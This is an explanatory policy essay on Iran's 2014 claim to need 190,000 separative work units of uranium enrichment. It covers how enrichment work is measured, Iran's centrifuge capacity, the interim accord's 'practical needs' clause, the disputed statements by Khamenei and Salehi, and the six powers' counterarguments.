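# Iran's claim to need 190,000 separative work units: civilian need as a basis for limits in the nuclear talks

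## What separative work measures, and how "practical needs" entered the talks

On 7 July 2014 Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, said in a speech in Tehran that the country had an "absolute need" for uranium enrichment capacity of 190,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel for most nuclear reactors and, carried further, into material for bombs. SWUs measure the amount of enrichment work a plant does. Khamenei's figure was ten to twenty times Iran's capacity at the time, according to *Iran's Highly Enriched Bargaining Chip* (2014), an article from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

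Iran was then negotiating with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany, a group diplomats call the P5+1, for a lasting settlement in which Iran would limit its nuclear programme and the six powers would lift sanctions. In an interim accord the previous November, the parties had agreed that any enrichment Iran kept should be consistent with "practical needs". Under that wording, any figure for Iran's needs was also a claim to enrichment capacity, and the parties went on to argue over what Iran needed, when it would need it and who was entitled to judge.

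### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction on its own. Power reactors mostly run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts as low-enriched.

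The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, describes how centrifuges do this. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a gas, and spin it at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates so little that engineers connect many in a cascade, passing the richer gas forward to the next machine and the poorer gas back to the previous one. The waste from the poorer end, called tails, still contains some uranium-235, usually 0.2 to 0.4 percent. This share is the tails assay. Operators can choose a lower assay to save natural uranium, but this takes more separative work.

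The enrichment process is the same whether or not the uranium is meant for reactor fuel, as Iran's own plants showed. Until January 2014, Iran fed uranium already enriched to 5 percent into some of its cascades to produce uranium enriched to 20 percent. When the interim accord took effect, it fed natural uranium into the same cascades instead, and they produced uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded the change in a report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014).

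Reactor fuel is also much closer to bomb material than the percentages suggest. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To raise that share to 5 percent, a plant must remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms, leaving seven in 140. Reaching 93 percent then requires removing only about 132 more. This simplification ignores the uranium-235 lost in the tails, and separative work is not proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the full calculation leads to the same conclusion. By Holdren's figures, someone who starts a bomb programme from 5 percent fuel has already done 71 percent of the work.

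The SWU measures this effort. It is not a weight of uranium, although people usually quote it per kilogram of product. The SWU needed for a kilogram depend on how rich the feed is, how rich the product must be and how much uranium-235 stays in the tails, but not on the type of machine. With tails of 0.3 percent, Holdren gives 7.3 SWU for a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent from natural uranium, and 202 SWU for a kilogram enriched to 93 percent. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year.

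Bomb material takes far more work per kilogram than fuel, but a large power reactor consumes about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, while a bomb needs only 25 to 50 kilograms of uranium at 93 percent, depending on the design. Holdren puts the work for one bomb at roughly 5,000 to 10,000 SWU, so a plant just big enough to keep one large power reactor running could instead enrich enough uranium for some 15 to 30 bombs a year. The main difficulty with using civilian need as a yardstick is that a country that wants to fuel its own power reactors has to build far more capacity than a country that only wants a bomb.

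### Capacity and the number of machines

Journalists and negotiators often counted centrifuges, as inspectors can, but the count is a poor guide to capacity because models differ so much in output. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, is based on a design that the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole from a European company and later passed on. Iran at first claimed that each IR-1 produced 2 to 3 SWU a year. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* puts the actual figure at about 0.8. People often round this up to one, so they count 10,000 IR-1s as about 10,000 SWU a year.

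The estimates below for newer Iranian models come from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), and the figure for Western commercial machines comes from Holdren. The last column is calculated by division.

| Centrifuge | SWU a year per machine | Machines needed for 10,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.8 to 1 | 10,000 to 12,500 |
| IR-2m | 4 to 5 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| IR-6 | 6 to 10 | 1,000 to 1,700 |
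| IR-8 | 16 to 24 | 400 to 600 |
| Modern Western commercial model | 50 | 200 |

The upper figures for the IR-6 and IR-8 are claims by Iranian officials or media. Iran Watch notes that they may be based on kilograms of uranium hexafluoride instead of the usual kilograms of uranium, which would make them 1.47 times too large. In 2014, the IR-8 was a single prototype that Iran had not connected to anything.

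A limit on the number of machines would therefore be of little use unless it also specified the model, because a state could keep to it and still multiply its capacity several times over by replacing old centrifuges with new ones. *Iran and the P5+1* (2014), a set of proposals for the final agreement by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, avoided this problem by stating its ceilings in SWU. It was published two months before Khamenei's speech. Khamenei's figure, also in SWU, fixed an amount of work but left open whether Iran would do it with a very large number of IR-1s or with a few thousand newer machines that it had yet to perfect.

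### What Iran had in mid-2014

Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed for production and was running roughly 10,000 of them. Most were in the main plant at Natanz, in central Iran, where the IAEA counted 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2ms. Only 9,156 of these IR-1s and none of the IR-2ms were enriching uranium. Another 2,710 IR-1s were at Fordow, an underground site near Qom, where four of sixteen cascades were in use. A further 328 IR-1s were running in a pilot plant at Natanz, which also housed nearly 400 research machines.

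The inspectors made these counts in October 2014, but they also hold for the summer. Iran had promised in the interim accord not to install more centrifuges, and the IAEA's May report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2014), records no additions at the production cascades.

The running machines had a capacity of 8,000 to 10,000 SWU a year. If Iran had switched on everything it had installed, the total would have been between 19,000 and 24,000. The IR-2ms made up only a twentieth of the machines but would have supplied more than a fifth of that work. CNAS probably gave its comparison with Khamenei's figure as a range because the result depends on whether the idle machines are counted.

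On the other side of the ledger were three reactors, two working and one unfinished:

- Bushehr-1, on the Persian Gulf, was Iran's only power reactor. Russia had built it and supplied its fuel.
- The Tehran Research Reactor, a small 5-megawatt machine, made medical isotopes and served for research and training. It ran on uranium enriched to 20 percent, in small quantities.
- The heavy-water reactor at Arak was still under construction, and Iran had stopped installing major components there under the interim accord. Its design called for natural uranium, so it would have needed no enrichment at all. The powers worried about it for another reason, the plutonium in its spent fuel.

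So in 2014 Iran had one reactor whose appetite for enriched uranium was large, and that reactor was getting its fuel from abroad.

### The clause in the interim accord

Iran and the six powers concluded the interim accord, officially the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Iran froze parts of its programme for a renewable six-month term and received limited sanctions relief. The UN Security Council had for years demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, and the International Crisis Group points out that Geneva was the first time the six powers agreed to Iran keeping some of it. They then needed a principle for deciding how large the enrichment programme could be.

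The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), agreed by Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the European name for the six powers), lists elements of the final settlement on its last page. These include a "mutually defined enrichment programme with mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs". The parties were also to agree limits on the level of enrichment, capacity, where enrichment took place and stocks of enriched uranium, all "for a period to be agreed upon". After that period, Iran's programme would be treated like that of any other state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test of need would apply only for the duration of the deal.

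The word "mutually" occurs twice, which gave each side a veto over the result. The drafters did not write "Iran's needs" or "fuel needs", or mention civilian reactors at this point, although the accord as a whole is about keeping the programme peaceful. A programme much larger than the need would presumably not be "consistent with" it, but it is unclear whether a much smaller one would be. Iran could therefore use the same words to treat need as a minimum that the powers used to treat it as a maximum. The preamble does not settle the question, since it describes the same future programme as one with "practical limits".

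The accord set up a Joint Commission to monitor the first-stage measures and gave the IAEA the job of verifying them. Neither had a mandate to assess how much enrichment Iran needed, and a dispute over who should decide soon followed. Early in 2014 Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, told Congress that a civilian programme did not need Fordow or the Arak reactor. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, replied, "This decision is ours and relates to our independence." Einhorn, a former State Department official, recounts the exchange in *Avoiding Stalemate in the Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2014), but still thought that discussing needs would make for a calmer negotiation than haggling over centrifuges. The International Crisis Group disagreed, arguing that needs are "a matter of interpretation" and that the two sides interpreted them differently.

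Iran's civilian need depended on which reactors were counted. One could count only those that existed, or add the ones Iran was discussing with Russia, the four small research reactors it said it would build, or a power reactor of its own design at Darkhovin. Iran's broader official target was 20,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity, about twenty times Bushehr's output. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) cites American documents from the 1970s in which the Shah's government already planned for more than 20,000 megawatts by 1994. This history could show that the ambition was sincere, or that Iranian governments repeatedly fell short of it.

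Iran's practical needs depended heavily on which reactors were counted. In March 2014 Mark Hibbs, in *Iran's Centrifuges and Bushehr*, reported speculation that the powers might let Iran run 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges, enough to make research-reactor fuel. By his rough estimate, fuel for one Bushehr-type reactor would take 100,000 SWU a year. Making even a quarter of that fuel would have required more centrifuges than Iran then had.

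The accord does not specify how far ahead a need may lie and still be "practical". It describes the final deal only as "long-term", and Iran's need could be quite different in the first year of such a deal and the fifteenth. Russia's contract to fuel Bushehr covered the reactor's first ten years, and the reactor had started up in 2011. A need that was nil in 2014 might therefore conceivably arise around 2021, unless Russia continued to supply the fuel, as it was willing to do. Enrichment plants also take years to build, so Iran could argue that it had to start well before the fuel was due.

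Dina Esfandiary and Tabatabai, writing during the talks, identified a sticking point over whether imported fuel removed Iran's need to enrich. The powers held that foreign suppliers already met Iran's requirements, while Tehran held that depending on them left it vulnerable. The accord can support either view. A few lines below the clause on needs, it provides for the final settlement to include cooperation on "the supply of modern nuclear fuel". An American could read that as a substitute for Iranian enrichment, but an Iranian could read it as an addition, since the accord also provides for enrichment.

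Another consideration was breakout time, which the text of the accord never mentions. This is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from its declared plants and stocks. It does not include the time needed to turn that material into a weapon.

*Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the 2015 agreement, gives 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the usual benchmark for "enough". More enrichment capacity shortens breakout time, as does a larger or more enriched starting stock. Hibbs considered a longer breakout time a primary objective of the interim accord, and inferred that the negotiators should rule out any reading of "practical needs" that would justify a large number of centrifuges. The International Crisis Group described the same motive more critically, saying that the powers were trying to define Iran's needs in order to lengthen its breakout time. On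 that account, the powers had a capacity in mind before they asked what the reactors required.

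## Iran's case: 190,000 SWU to fuel Bushehr without Russia

### What Khamenei said and how the press misquoted it

Khamenei was speaking to senior officials, including President Hassan Rouhani, while Iran's negotiators were in Vienna, less than two weeks before the deadline for a final agreement. He said the other side had started at 500 and 1,000 SWU and now wanted Iran to be satisfied with 10,000, which he said was about what 10,000 of Iran's old centrifuges produced. Al-Monitor's *Chief of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization clarifies nuclear needs* translates his next sentence as "Our officials say that we need 190,000 SWU." He added that Iran might not need this much that year, or in two or five years, "but this is the final need of the country".

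He credited the number to his officials and gave no date for it. The Iran Primer's *Latest on Nuke Talks* (2014) has "absolute need" where Al-Monitor's translation has "final need". The difference matters a little, because a final need sounds like the point at which Iran would have enough, while an absolute need sounds like something Iran would not bargain over.

Khamenei's office published its own account in French, *Audience accordée aux responsables de divers appareils administratifs et militaires* (leader.ir, 2014). It contrasts 10,000 SWU with "at least" 190,000 and attributes the larger number to nuclear officials, but omits the remark about timing. Someone who read only this version could easily have concluded that Iran wanted the capacity immediately.

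News agencies added two errors. The first was to report SWU as a number of centrifuges. TASS did this in the headline *Iran to need 190,000 nuclear centrifuges in future* (2014). Moghtader and Dahl's Reuters story, *Iran's Supreme Leader calls for more enrichment capacity*, put "190,000 centrifuges" inside a direct quotation from the Supreme Leader, but another version of the story, *Iran's supreme leader calls for more nuclear enrichment capacity* (2014), quotes him correctly. A week later Reuters again wrote that he had suggested a need for 190,000 centrifuges.

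The mistake would hardly have mattered if Iran had meant to use only IR-1s. But Iranian officials hoped to build centrifuges that could each produce 24 SWU a year, and 190,000 of those would have produced about 4.6 million SWU a year, 24 times what Khamenei asked for.

The second error was in the date. The Peninsula's *Khamenei wants more enrichment* (2014), an AFP story, quotes Khamenei as saying that the need would come "in two to five years". He had said that it might not come even in five. The misquotation put the need between 2016 and 2019, when Russia would still be under contract to fuel Bushehr, and reversed the meaning of a remark that played down the urgency.

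Khamenei's description of the powers' position is harder to check. HaghighatNejad (2014), in *Iran's Leader Reveals Nuclear Secrets*, quotes a source close to the talks who said that the lower figures were exactly those the Americans had proposed in private. In public, Western governments wanted Iran to have fewer than 10,000 centrifuges in total, according to the Guardian's *Iran needs greater uranium enrichment capacity, says Ayatollah Ali Khamenei* (2014), or a number in the low thousands, according to Reuters. If HaghighatNejad's source was right, Khamenei had disclosed an offer more generous than any the powers had admitted to, which would have let Iran keep roughly the capacity it was already running.

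### Salehi's explanations

Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), explained the number to Iranian journalists the following day. He told all of them that Iran measured its needs in SWU, not in centrifuges, but he was less consistent about which reactors he meant.

In *Iran needs 190.000 enrichment SWUs for N. plant annual fuel* (2014), from the student news agency ISNA, Iran's atomic chief, Salehi, says that Iran needs 190,000 SWU to make a year's fuel for Bushehr, and he mentions no other reactor. In the Young Journalists Club's *Salehi* (2014), the same figure also covers the research reactor in Tehran and the unfinished one at Arak. He included all three again in a television interview, where, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Atomic Chief Outlines Country's Enrichment Need in TV Interview* (2014), he called the figure a minimum and said that Iran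 would need it when the Russian fuel contract ran out in eight years.

The discrepancy makes little difference to the total. An Iranian estimate published the following week put the Tehran reactor's needs at 830 SWU a year. *How big is 190,000 SWU?* (King's College London, 2014) puts Arak's at 1,170 to 2,340 SWU, depending on the final design. Together the two reactors would need less than 2 percent of the 190,000 SWU, so Salehi was in effect talking about Bushehr each time. His mention of Arak is still odd, because the reactor's original design needed no enriched uranium. He presumably assumed that Iran would redesign it, which was under discussion in Vienna.

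Three months earlier, he had put the need in centrifuges. According to Trend's *AEOI* (2014), he said on 13 April that Natanz would need 50,000 first-generation machines to make the 30 tonnes of enriched uranium that Bushehr used in a year. Iran had about 20,000 there, so it would have to build another 30,000. It had made only seven or eight tonnes since the programme began, and would need another eight years before it could supply the reactor.

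The 50,000 centrifuges cited in April and the 190,000 SWU cited in July were probably meant to meet the same fuel target. In January 2015, in Tasnim's *Iran Needs 30 Tons of Enriched Uranium A Year*, Salehi said that 190,000 SWU would supply 30 tonnes for Bushehr, the same tonnage he had given in April. Each of 50,000 machines would have to produce 3.8 SWU a year to do that much work, so in April he was apparently using a figure close to the IR-1's nominal output of just over 3. By July he was saying on television that the machines actually produced less than 2. At their actual output of about 0.8, 50,000 of them would have provided 40,000 SWU, around a fifth of what he said Bushehr needed.

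The same confusion probably explains a third number. During the talks, an unnamed Iranian official told Reuters that each power plant would require at least 100,000 IR-1s. Kimball and Davenport, in *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, dismissed this as an opening position. Dividing 190,000 SWU by an output of just under two SWU per centrifuge also gives this number.

| Date | What Salehi said Iran needed | For which reactors | When |
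|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2014 | 50,000 first-generation centrifuges, to make 30 tonnes a year | Bushehr | Eight years away |
| 8 July 2014, to ISNA | 190,000 SWU a year | Bushehr | No date reported |
| 8 July 2014, to YJC and on television | 190,000 SWU a year | Bushehr, Tehran and Arak | In eight years |
| 24 November 2014 | 190,000 SWU a year | None named in the report | Within eight years |
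| January 2015 | 190,000 SWU a year, to make 30 tonnes | Bushehr | In eight years |

The eight-year horizon stayed the same between April 2014 and January 2015, which moved its end from 2022 to 2023, although Salehi tied it to a contract with a fixed end. Other Iranian accounts put that end in 2021. Salehi may have meant "eight years" as an approximation, but he was imprecise about a date on which Iran based its claim.

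He was also optimistic about the centrifuges, saying that Iran would need fewer than 10,000 of them, about as many as it was already running, if each had a capacity of 24 SWU. ISNA quoted him as though Iran already had such machines, but YJC reported him saying the same day that they were still being tested and were four years from mass production. Experts told The Guardian that even this timeline was far-fetched, because Iranian technicians had struggled for years to perfect the much weaker IR-2m. Iran would have needed well over 200,000 of the centrifuges it could make in quantity to reach 190,000 SWU.

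### Why make the fuel at home

Salehi had said how much enrichment capacity Iran wanted and roughly when, but not why Iran should enrich at all while Russia was willing to sell it fuel. NuclearEnergy.ir, a quasi-official Iranian website, addressed that question in a 14 July report, which The Iran Primer's *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs* summarises. The website calculated that Bushehr required 190,738 SWU a year and called this conservative because it had not allowed for 10 percent waste. It accepted that Iran would not need the capacity until the Russian contract expired in 2021, and its argument concerned what should happen then.

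They began by arguing that foreign suppliers had repeatedly let Iran down, citing Eurodif, a European enrichment company in which Iran held a stake, and the refusal to supply fuel for the Tehran reactor in 2009. They concluded that Iran should stop depending on a single source.

Next they considered the cost of a cut in fuel supply, which would leave an expensive reactor idle and earning nothing. Using an estimate by Frank von Hippel, an American nuclear physicist, they put this cost at $4 billion a year if Iran carried out its plan for 20 reactors. In 2014 it had one, Bushehr. If the cost is proportional to the number of reactors, idling Bushehr would cost Iran about $200 million a year, which is a much weaker reason to build an enrichment plant.

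The authors also wanted industrial-scale enrichment as a technological objective in itself. They accepted that Iran might well import fuel for its later reactors, but argued that it should have the plant and the experience to take over if a supplier stopped delivering. They made the same case for learning to manufacture fuel rods, which Iran was not yet doing for power reactors. Bushehr can use enriched uranium only in finished fuel assemblies, and the authors reported that Iran was negotiating with Russia over making these jointly in Iran after 2021.

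A sufficiently reliable guarantee of Russian fuel would remove Iran's reason to enrich if that reason is distrust of Russia, but not if it is to master the technology. The powers could hardly accept mastering the technology as a "practical need" without accepting it from any state that wanted to learn to enrich. It also doesn't establish a need for 190,000 SWU, since a much smaller plant would teach Iranian engineers a good deal, though perhaps not how to run one at commercial scale.

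The last part of the report warned against reducing Iran's enrichment to "a symbolic and meaningless program". The powers were then talking of a few thousand centrifuges. The report argued that a programme of that size would amount to scrapping the whole fuel cycle, the chain of industrial steps from uranium ore to finished fuel, and would throw away the work of thousands of scientists. A few thousand IR-1s could indeed not fuel any power reactor. But neither could everything Iran had installed by 2014, which the report put at a little over 22,000 SWU, so by the report's standard the existing programme was not meaningful either.

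### The plan for 20,000 megawatts

Iran's case for fuelling one reactor also drew on its plan to build many more. In his April remarks, Salehi said that Iran should reach its target of 20,000 megawatts within 20 years. Iranian officials often mentioned the plan and the 190,000 SWU together, as if the figure followed from the plan.

If one reactor needs 190,000 SWU a year, the twenty that Iranian officials talked about would need 3.8 million, assuming they were the same size. King's College London called 190,000 an odd number, clearly too high for Bushehr alone and much too low for such a fleet. NuclearEnergy.ir avoided the difficulty by supposing that Iran might buy fuel for its additional reactors abroad. This is coherent, but it concedes that Iran could accept imported fuel for most of its nuclear electricity. It also means that Iran's own plant could have replaced a lost supply for only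 about one reactor in twenty.

Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators who had moved to Princeton, gave the fullest defence of the larger ambition. In *How much nuclear power does Iran need?*, written in February, five months before the speech, Mousavian (2014) argued that the phrase "practical needs" obliged the parties to settle how much nuclear electricity Iran required, and that they should base the answer on the economics of Iran's power supply.

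Mousavian answered the common objection that a country with so much oil has no use for reactors. He pointed out that nobody had raised it in the 1970s, when the Shah planned 23 nuclear plants with American support for a population a third the size. Iran's oil consumption had since risen from 1.3 million barrels a day in 2001 to 1.9 million in 2010, and the country might turn from an oil exporter into an importer, as Indonesia had. Saudi Arabia was planning 16 reactors, and the United Arab Emirates was already building. Mousavian granted that a single reactor at Bushehr did not justify the money spent on the site, but he took this as a reason to add two to four more. Iran was arranging with Russia to build four, with work on the first due to start in 2014.

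The studies he cited are less helpful to the official plan than the rest of his article. The figure of 20,000 megawatts comes from the Stanford Research Institute, which in 1973 recommended that Iran reach it by 1994. Later Iranian studies arrived at about half as much:

- A study of 1994, by a state planning institute and Sharif University, put the best nuclear share at 11,000 of 52,000 megawatts in 2021.
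- The AEOI itself put it at 10,000 megawatts for the same year, or 12.5 percent of the total.
- The state electricity company, using a standard planning model, recommended 8,000 of 120,000 megawatts for 2031, which is less than 7 percent.

Mousavian thought that a higher oil price should favour nuclear power, since the 1994 study had assumed only $30 a barrel. Even so, the latest study he had gave nuclear power the smallest share. He did not defend 20,000 megawatts as a current requirement. He asked the Iranian government to prepare an updated study of the best nuclear share and present it to the six powers. In July, NuclearEnergy.ir published a narrower calculation that covered only the fuel for one existing reactor.

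Mousavian expected the amount of nuclear electricity Iran needed to be critical in setting its level of enrichment. But all his evidence is about whether Iran should build reactors, and a country can build reactors and buy the fuel. To justify centrifuges as well, Iran still needed the argument about unreliable suppliers.

### What the speech was for

Iran's negotiators had been stating large requirements in private for months. Khamenei's reasons for doing so in public, in the last two weeks before a deadline, were immediately disputed. The previous December, he had said he would leave the details to the diplomats.

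Western diplomats mostly thought that Khamenei was limiting his own delegation's freedom to compromise. One of them told Reuters that the Iranians in Vienna had seemed "taken aback", and two Iranian sources confirmed it. Western intelligence analysts, in an assessment seen by Reuters, concluded that Khamenei had not coordinated the speech with his negotiators. They thought he meant it as "a directive upon his negotiating team" and as a signal to everyone else that the team had no mandate to compromise on capacity. A relative of Khamenei gave Reuters a similar but more favourable account, saying that he had felt it essential to state his red lines publicly so that neither side would misunderstand them.

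All these sources are anonymous, and the intelligence analysts worked for governments that were bargaining with Iran. But Iranian and Western officials had given their account some support earlier in July, when they said that Iran was lowering its demands to well below the figure Khamenei went on to use. If so, he may have been stopping that concession.

Outside observers were less sure that anything had changed. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American non-proliferation official, told The Guardian that Khamenei had said nothing different from what the Iranian negotiators were saying privately. He thought the harm lay in saying it openly, which "boxes in the negotiators and makes it harder to climb down". Brookings' *Reading Between the Red Lines*, a commentary from October 2014, is even more sceptical. It points to the lack of hard evidence that Iran had been flexible on enrichment before the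 speech, and suggests that Iranian diplomats found an immovable leader useful because they could claim to be bargaining in good faith and blame him for what they refused.

In IPS's *Khamenei Remarks Show Both Sides Maneuvre on Enrichment* (2014), the journalist Gareth Porter interpreted Iran's figure as an opening bid. He argued that both sides had started from demands they knew they could not win. The powers had asked for cuts to a few hundred centrifuges and were now moving up to 10,000 SWU. Iran answered with almost twice the 100,000 SWU that a Princeton group thought Bushehr needed, so that it could later settle for a smaller increase. Porter's main evidence was the remark about timing, which seemed to leave Iran free to stay near its existing level for several years and expand afterwards. An American official had said on 3 July that industrial-scale enrichment was not under consideration,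 but also that Iran could make its own choices once the agreement ended. The dispute might therefore come down to how long the agreement should last.

Trita Parsi, who headed an Iranian-American advocacy group, also saw flexibility in Khamenei's remarks. He told The Guardian that Khamenei had cited his experts "rather than coming down hard with his own firm stance" and left the timeline open.

Porter's reading fits the wording well but explains the number less well, because Salehi had been asking for 30 tonnes of fuel a year since April. If the AEOI exaggerated the requirement, it did so well before the speech. This gives some support to the plainest interpretation, Salehi's own, that 190,000 SWU was "our real need, the most basic need", over eight years. Mohammad Ali Shabani, an analyst in Tehran, likewise told Moghtader and Dahl that the statement matched what Iran's negotiators had been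 saying for months. But an honest estimate of long-term need can also serve as a bargaining position, and the timing suggests that Khamenei wanted it to.

Iran's next move is probably better evidence than anyone's interpretation. Within days, its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, made what the Brookings commentary calls Iran's first substantive proposal on enrichment. He offered to keep capacity at its current level and take measures to make the enriched uranium harder to use in weapons, but he offered no reductions. One would expect this offer if Khamenei had let his negotiators postpone the 190,000 SWU but forbidden them to accept cuts. Fitzpatrick had already told Moghtader and Dahl that he suspected Khamenei had ruled out cuts.

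The deadline passed without a deal, and the parties extended it to 24 November. In early October, a week before the next round of talks, Khamenei's website published an illustrated list of eleven red lines for the negotiators. FDD's *Khamenei's Expanding Nuclear Redlines* (2014), from a Washington think tank critical of the talks, traces five of the eleven to a similar list from April. The demand for 190,000 SWU was not one of those five. FDD's analyst took the longer list as a sign that Iran was hardening its stance. AFP's *Iran issues 'red lines' ahead of key nuclear talks* quotes the demand as "the absolute need for Iran's uranium enrichment capacity to be 190,000 SWU". An English version reproduced by Israel National News mistakenly gives the figure as "190 SWUs", which is the capacity of about 240 IR-1 centrifuges.

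Neither wording mentions Khamenei's officials or the years that might pass before the need arose, the two details in which Parsi had seen room for compromise. When a reporter asked whether the Iranian delegation was really insisting on these terms, the American State Department's spokeswoman, Jennifer Psaki, replied that Iranian officials "have their own political audience". The Tower's *Iran's Supreme Leader Emphasizes "Red Lines", Widens Gaps in Nuclear Talks* reports that another reporter then asked how a tweet in English, on a service that Iran blocked, could be meant for Iranians.

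In his January 2015 interview, Salehi again tied Iran's needs to the end of the Russian contract. He said that Iran was enriching 2.5 tonnes of uranium a year and would need 30 at that point, and he complained that the West would not agree even to that.

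## The six powers' case: small present need and a limit on time to a bomb

The six powers refused Iran a plant that could make 30 tonnes of fuel a year because they did not think Iran needed to make its own fuel and feared that such a plant could also produce the uranium for a bomb within days.

### Which needs counted

In a telephone briefing from Vienna on 3 July 2014, four days before Khamenei's speech, a reporter asked a senior American official how the United States answered Iran's argument that it needed to produce all the fuel for its own reactors. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the P5+1/Iran Discussions* (2014), the official replies that Iran already had enough fuel for the Tehran reactor and that Russia had always supplied Bushehr, and asks, "So from our perspective, what is the specific need?" The United States would have preferred no enrichment in Iran,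 but it was willing to discuss any need Iran could identify, as long as the resulting programme was a fraction of the existing one.

The official accepted the test of "practical needs" but interpreted it narrowly. In the official's view, a reactor created a need for enrichment only if Iran itself had to enrich the fuel while the agreement was in force. Bushehr therefore added nothing to the total, because Russia was supplying its fuel.

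Einhorn's *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014) had already gone through Iran's reactors one by one in March. According to IPS, the paper is widely thought to reflect the Obama administration's thinking. The table combines Einhorn's account with the Iranian estimate for the Tehran reactor and calculations from *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, by four Princeton researchers (Glaser, Mian and colleagues, 2014).

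| Reactor | Position in 2014 | Enrichment needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor | Running, with about ten years' fuel in stock | 830 SWU |
| Arak, if Iran redesigned it to use 5 percent fuel at 10 to 20 megawatts | Unfinished | 750 to 1,500 SWU |
| Four planned research reactors of 10 megawatts | First one still in design | 1,500 SWU each |
| Darkhovin, a 360-megawatt power reactor | 15 to 20 years away | About 35,000 IR-1s |
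| Bushehr-1 | Running on Russian fuel | 100,000 SWU (Princeton) or 190,000 SWU (Iran) |

Iran therefore had almost no immediate need to enrich. Its one working research reactor had fuel until the mid-2020s, and the others did not exist yet.

Iran's need over a whole agreement is less clear. If Iran had finished Arak and built all four research reactors, the first three rows would add up to as much as 8,300 SWU a year, about the capacity it was already running. Einhorn's number was smaller partly because he assumed Iran would start from uranium it had already enriched to 3.5 percent, so each new research reactor would need only about 350 IR-1s. He also doubted that Iran had any use for four new reactors once Arak was working. Glaser and colleagues give this some support, noting that Iran would have had more high-power research reactors than any other state without nuclear weapons.

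### The figures the powers put forward

According to Khamenei, the powers first proposed 500 and 1,000 SWU. The lower figure is less than the 830 SWU needed for the Tehran reactor alone, so it makes sense only if the powers counted that reactor's stock of fuel and put the present need at zero, or if they expected to be bargained up. IPS reports that Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, described a similar position in public on 14 June, when he said that the West wanted to cut Iran's centrifuges to "several hundred".

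Most other figures from the Western side were in the thousands:

- Einhorn recommended a limit between 2,000 and 6,000 IR-1s, depending on how much enriched uranium Iran kept in stock.
- The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comments on the Princeton Group's Proposal on Iran* (2014), from a Washington research group that advised a strict line, put the ceiling consistent with the American position at 3,000 to 4,000 SWU a year.
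- Nicoullaud, in *When Negotiating With Iran, Mind the Russians*, gave the long-standing Western goal as 4,000 to 6,000 SWU. He had been France's ambassador in Tehran.

The parties settled on 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, according to the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*. That number is within Einhorn's range.

Khamenei said that by July the powers had raised their figure to 10,000 SWU, but no American official confirmed this. According to Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on P5+1 Negotiations* (2014), an official told reporters five days after his speech that Iran would have to reduce its current programme significantly.

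Iran itself had once proposed a figure in the powers' range. In Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on P5+1 Talks* (2014), from 20 June, a reporter reminded an American official that Iran offered in 2005 to stop at 3,000 centrifuges and put off industrial enrichment until it had built trust. The other side rejected the offer, and Iran went on to install 19,000. The official answered that circumstances had changed and that the concerns were probably "even more profound" than in 2005.

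### The Arms Control Association's rebuttal

On 3 July the American official had ruled out the industrial-scale enrichment that power reactors require, but only until the agreement ended, when Iran could make its own choices. On 12 July an American official put the agreement's duration in "double digits" of years, and Einhorn favoured about twenty. Russia's contract to fuel Bushehr would run out in 2021, well before either period ended, so the powers also had to explain why Iran would not need to enrich then.

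Kimball and Davenport, of the Arms Control Association in Washington, gave the most complete short reply. They were responding to the unnamed Iranian official who said that each power plant would need 100,000 IR-1s, but their argument applies equally to the 190,000 SWU. They wrote that Iran's claim assumed Russia would stop supplying fuel when the first contract ended. But Article 5 of the two countries' 1992 agreement on Bushehr provided for Russian fuel for the plant's "entire lifespan". Any further reactors that Iran bought from Russia would probably come with similar terms, and the first of those was at least a decade away.

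They therefore proposed that Iran halve its running centrifuges to about 5,000, enrich to no more than 3.5 percent and keep its stock of enriched uranium near zero. They accepted that its needs might grow in 15 or 20 years. The agreement should then allow more capacity only if Iran had settled the questions about its past experiments with possible military uses and had built power reactors for which it could not obtain foreign fuel.

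Kimball and Davenport overstate the case when they write that a few thousand IR-1s would be more than sufficient for Iran's foreseeable power-reactor needs. That is true only if those needs are zero, which they were trying to show.

Their last condition is also hard on Iran, which could not start to expand until foreign supply had failed and would then need years to build the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran would have had to make almost 15,000 IR-1s a year to reach Bushehr's requirement by 2021. Einhorn suggested covering the construction period with fuel banks and several reloads of finished fuel stored in Iran. If those arrangements were sound, Iran could wait for a supplier to fail before it began to build.

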